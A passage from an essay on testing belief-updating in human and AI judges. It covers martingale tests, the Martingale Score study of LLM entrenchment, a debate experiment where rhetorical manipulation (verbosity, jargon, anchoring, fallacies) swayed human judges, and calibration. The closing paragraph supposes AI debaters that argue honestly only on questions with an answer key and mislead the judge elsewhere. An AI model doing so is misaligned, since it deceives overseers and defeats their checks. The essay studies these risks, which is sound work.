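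Random errors in measuring beliefs also add movement. If a judge's belief stays at 0.5 but each report is too high or too low by 0.1 at random, movement averages 0.02 per step with no gain in certainty. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies martingale tests to AI agents, works out how this noise affects each test. Augenblick and Rabin think ordinary noise is far too small to explain the 20% they found for their forecasters.

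### What the Martingale Score picks up

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether AI models entrench themselves in their first opinion as they reason. They compared each model's belief at the start and end of a stretch of reasoning, over many questions, and fitted the line

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, models that start out more confident of a claim tend to gain more confidence in it, or lose less. If it is negative, they tend to lose more confidence, or gain less.

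They tested six models with three kinds of instructions on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 setups. The three exceptions were all paper decisions where the model was told to stick to its initial view, which should have made the score more positive. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was significant, but on paper decisions all 18 were positive and 11 were significant.

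He and colleagues interpret positive scores as entrenchment, but correct updating can also produce them when the initial beliefs are too close to 0.5. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to each claim in a group where 90% are true, and 0.4 to each claim in a group where 10% are true. After a signal that is right 80% of the time, correct updating raises the judge's average belief from 0.6 to 0.71 in the first group and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.29 in the second. The Martingale Score is about 1.05, far higher than any in the study. A model that opens with a cautious sentence and ends with a firm one could produce the same pattern, because the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, estimate the beliefs from the text. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human raters, but the humans were reading the same cautious sentences. Random misreadings can't explain the positive scores,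 since an initial estimate that is too high by chance makes the following change look too low.

In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. This makes the score useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors, because a bad starting belief could cause both. The study found no such link for paper decisions, and suggests that conference committees' decisions are too noisy to serve as the truth.

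He et al. cite Molavi's *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021) for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. Molavi's condition is much weaker, and even the jurors who all moved towards guilt satisfied it. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) adds that the average posterior must equal the prior if people's beliefs about the evidence they will see are correct, but need not if those beliefs may be wrong. A judge who fails a martingale test may therefore have updated badly or been wrong about what evidence to expect.

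A critic can avoid this ambiguity by using the judge's own expectations, which doesn't require knowing any true frequency. Before the witness speaks, the critic asks the judge how likely an identification is and what the judge would conclude with and without one. If a judge whose current probability is 0.5 says that an identification is as likely as not, and would move to 0.8 with one and 0.4 without, the average is 0.6 rather than 0.5, so the judge is incoherent.

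Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a test of this kind by having an AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. The model drew each answer from its own probabilities, so if those probabilities were coherent, their average over many runs should have stayed constant from one answer to the next. Instead it drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five answers drawn in advance removed most of the drift. A steady average is necessary for coherence but doesn't prove it, and the model could also settle on a wrong answer.

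### The same case told differently

In an invariance test, the critic presents the same case in two versions that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. Suppose a judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.85 after a plain argument for guilt and at 0.92 after the same argument in legal jargon. The reference answer is the same for both versions, whatever the reference model is, so at least one of the judge's answers is wrong. The reference answer also cancels when the critic subtracts one processing gap from the other, so the critic can tell that the jargon added 0.71 in log-odds without knowing either gap.

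*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment of this kind with human judges. The researchers took four detective stories with known culprits and had AI systems write a debate about each, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques, and left the other side's words and both opening statements unchanged. They made two versions for each combination of story, technique and side, which gave 64 manipulated debates in addition to the 4 originals. Each of 369 participants read one debate and said who they thought was the culprit.

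Overall, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single technique had a significant effect, although all four estimates were in the same direction.

| Technique | What the researchers changed | Shift towards that side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Where information appeared in the argument | 9.2 |
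| Fallacies | Flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Technical or legalistic wording | 7.2 |
| Verbosity | Longer speeches with an additional supporting reason | 11.1 |

The experiment changed content as well as style, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason, which an ideal Bayesian may respond to. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, so part of the overall shift may have been a proper response to content. Moving information around changes its emphasis but needn't change what the judge knows. Of the four changes, jargon is the cleanest test of style, but its effect taken alone could be due to chance.

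Even the relevance of jargon depends on the model. A judge might think that 60% of debaters who are right use technical language, compared with 40% of those who are wrong. For that judge, jargon has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The researchers gave the jargon to both sides equally often, so it carried no information about the culprit, but the participants didn't know that. A critic who uses an invariance test doesn't need a prior for guilt but must defend leaving out an arrow between the truth and the style of the argument. That is usually easier than defending a prior, especially if the critic tells the judge that a coin toss decided the style.

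The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the usual effect of these techniques. But a debater trained to win would also try many arguments and keep the persuasive ones.

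Speaking order seemed to matter more than any technique. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every version of a given story, and there were only four stories. The same difference would appear if the two stories in which the correct side spoke first were easier. To tell whether order mattered, the researchers would need to swap the speakers within each story.

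Nobody in this experiment judged both versions of a debate, so the results show that style moved people on average but not whose verdict it changed. A critic can run an AI judge many times on both versions and compare the difference between versions with the judge's ordinary variation between runs. Comparing versions can't reveal an error that is the same in both. A judge who dislikes the employee equally in plain English and in jargon will pass, and so will one who always says 0.5. The test also doesn't cover omitting the alibi receipt, because the receipt should affect the verdict.

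### Keeping score over many cases

Calibration is the only one of these tests that compares a judge's answers with the truth. The critic collects resolved cases in which the judge put the probability of guilt at 0.9 and counts how many of the accused were guilty. If the count is 78 out of 100, the judge was overconfident, because a calibrated judge would average 90 with a standard deviation of 3. The critic needs no prior, network or selection model, though the calculation assumes independent outcomes.

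A single case can't show that a judge is miscalibrated, since calibrated judges are sometimes wrong too. Even ten cases provide little evidence. If a calibrated judge gives a 0.9 probability of guilt in all ten, seven or fewer of the accused will be guilty about 7% of the time. Smaller errors take far more cases to detect. If only 85% of the people to whom a judge assigns 0.9 are guilty, a critic needs about 300 cases to have an 80% chance of noticing.

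The critic must also choose which cases to count together, which brings back the reference-class problem. Suppose 30% of the accused in one company are guilty, and a judge there correctly learns to answer 0.81 when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the judge moves to a company where 5% of the accused are guilty and keeps the same prior, only 34% of those given 0.81 will be guilty, even though the judge reads the evidence equally well in both places. Calibration can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose that among the accused to whom a judge assigns 0.9, 80% of the junior staff and all of the managers are guilty. If the two groups are the same size, the judge is calibrated overall but unfair to junior staff, whose probability of guilt is overstated.

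Filbry and colleagues call calibration "an external and orthogonal criterion" to coherence, and a judge can have either without the other. A judge who assigns a probability of 0.9 to guilt and 0.2 to innocence in the same cases is incoherent, because the two add up to more than 1, but the 0.9 is still calibrated if 90% of those defendants are guilty.

Errors in the record of outcomes can make a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. Suppose 90% of the accused to whom a judge gives 0.9 are guilty, but later investigations reach the wrong conclusion in one case in ten, whether the accused is guilty or innocent. Then only 82% will be recorded as guilty. The judge can also look overconfident if the resolved cases are unrepresentative. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to 1,000 people, of whom 900 are guilty, and later evidence settles half of the innocent people's cases but only 5% of the guilty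 people's. The record will then contain 50 innocent people and 45 guilty ones, so only 47% of the people in it will be guilty.

If nobody ever learns the truth, the critic has no outcomes to count. Court verdicts are a poor substitute, since a judge who shares the courts' mistakes will score better than one who avoids them. He et al. faced a mild version of this problem when they treated conference committees' decisions as the right answers. They cite an experiment in which two committees independently assessed the same papers and reached decisions with a correlation of only 0.58.

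The other option is to test the judge on similar questions with known answers and assume that its calibration carries over. Someone could do this for the judges of the COVID-19 debate by asking them about outbreaks with known origins. But it is hard to say which outbreaks are similar enough, and there may be too few of them to measure calibration. The assumption is riskier in AI debate, because debaters who can tell which questions have an answer key may argue honestly on those and mislead the judge on the rest.
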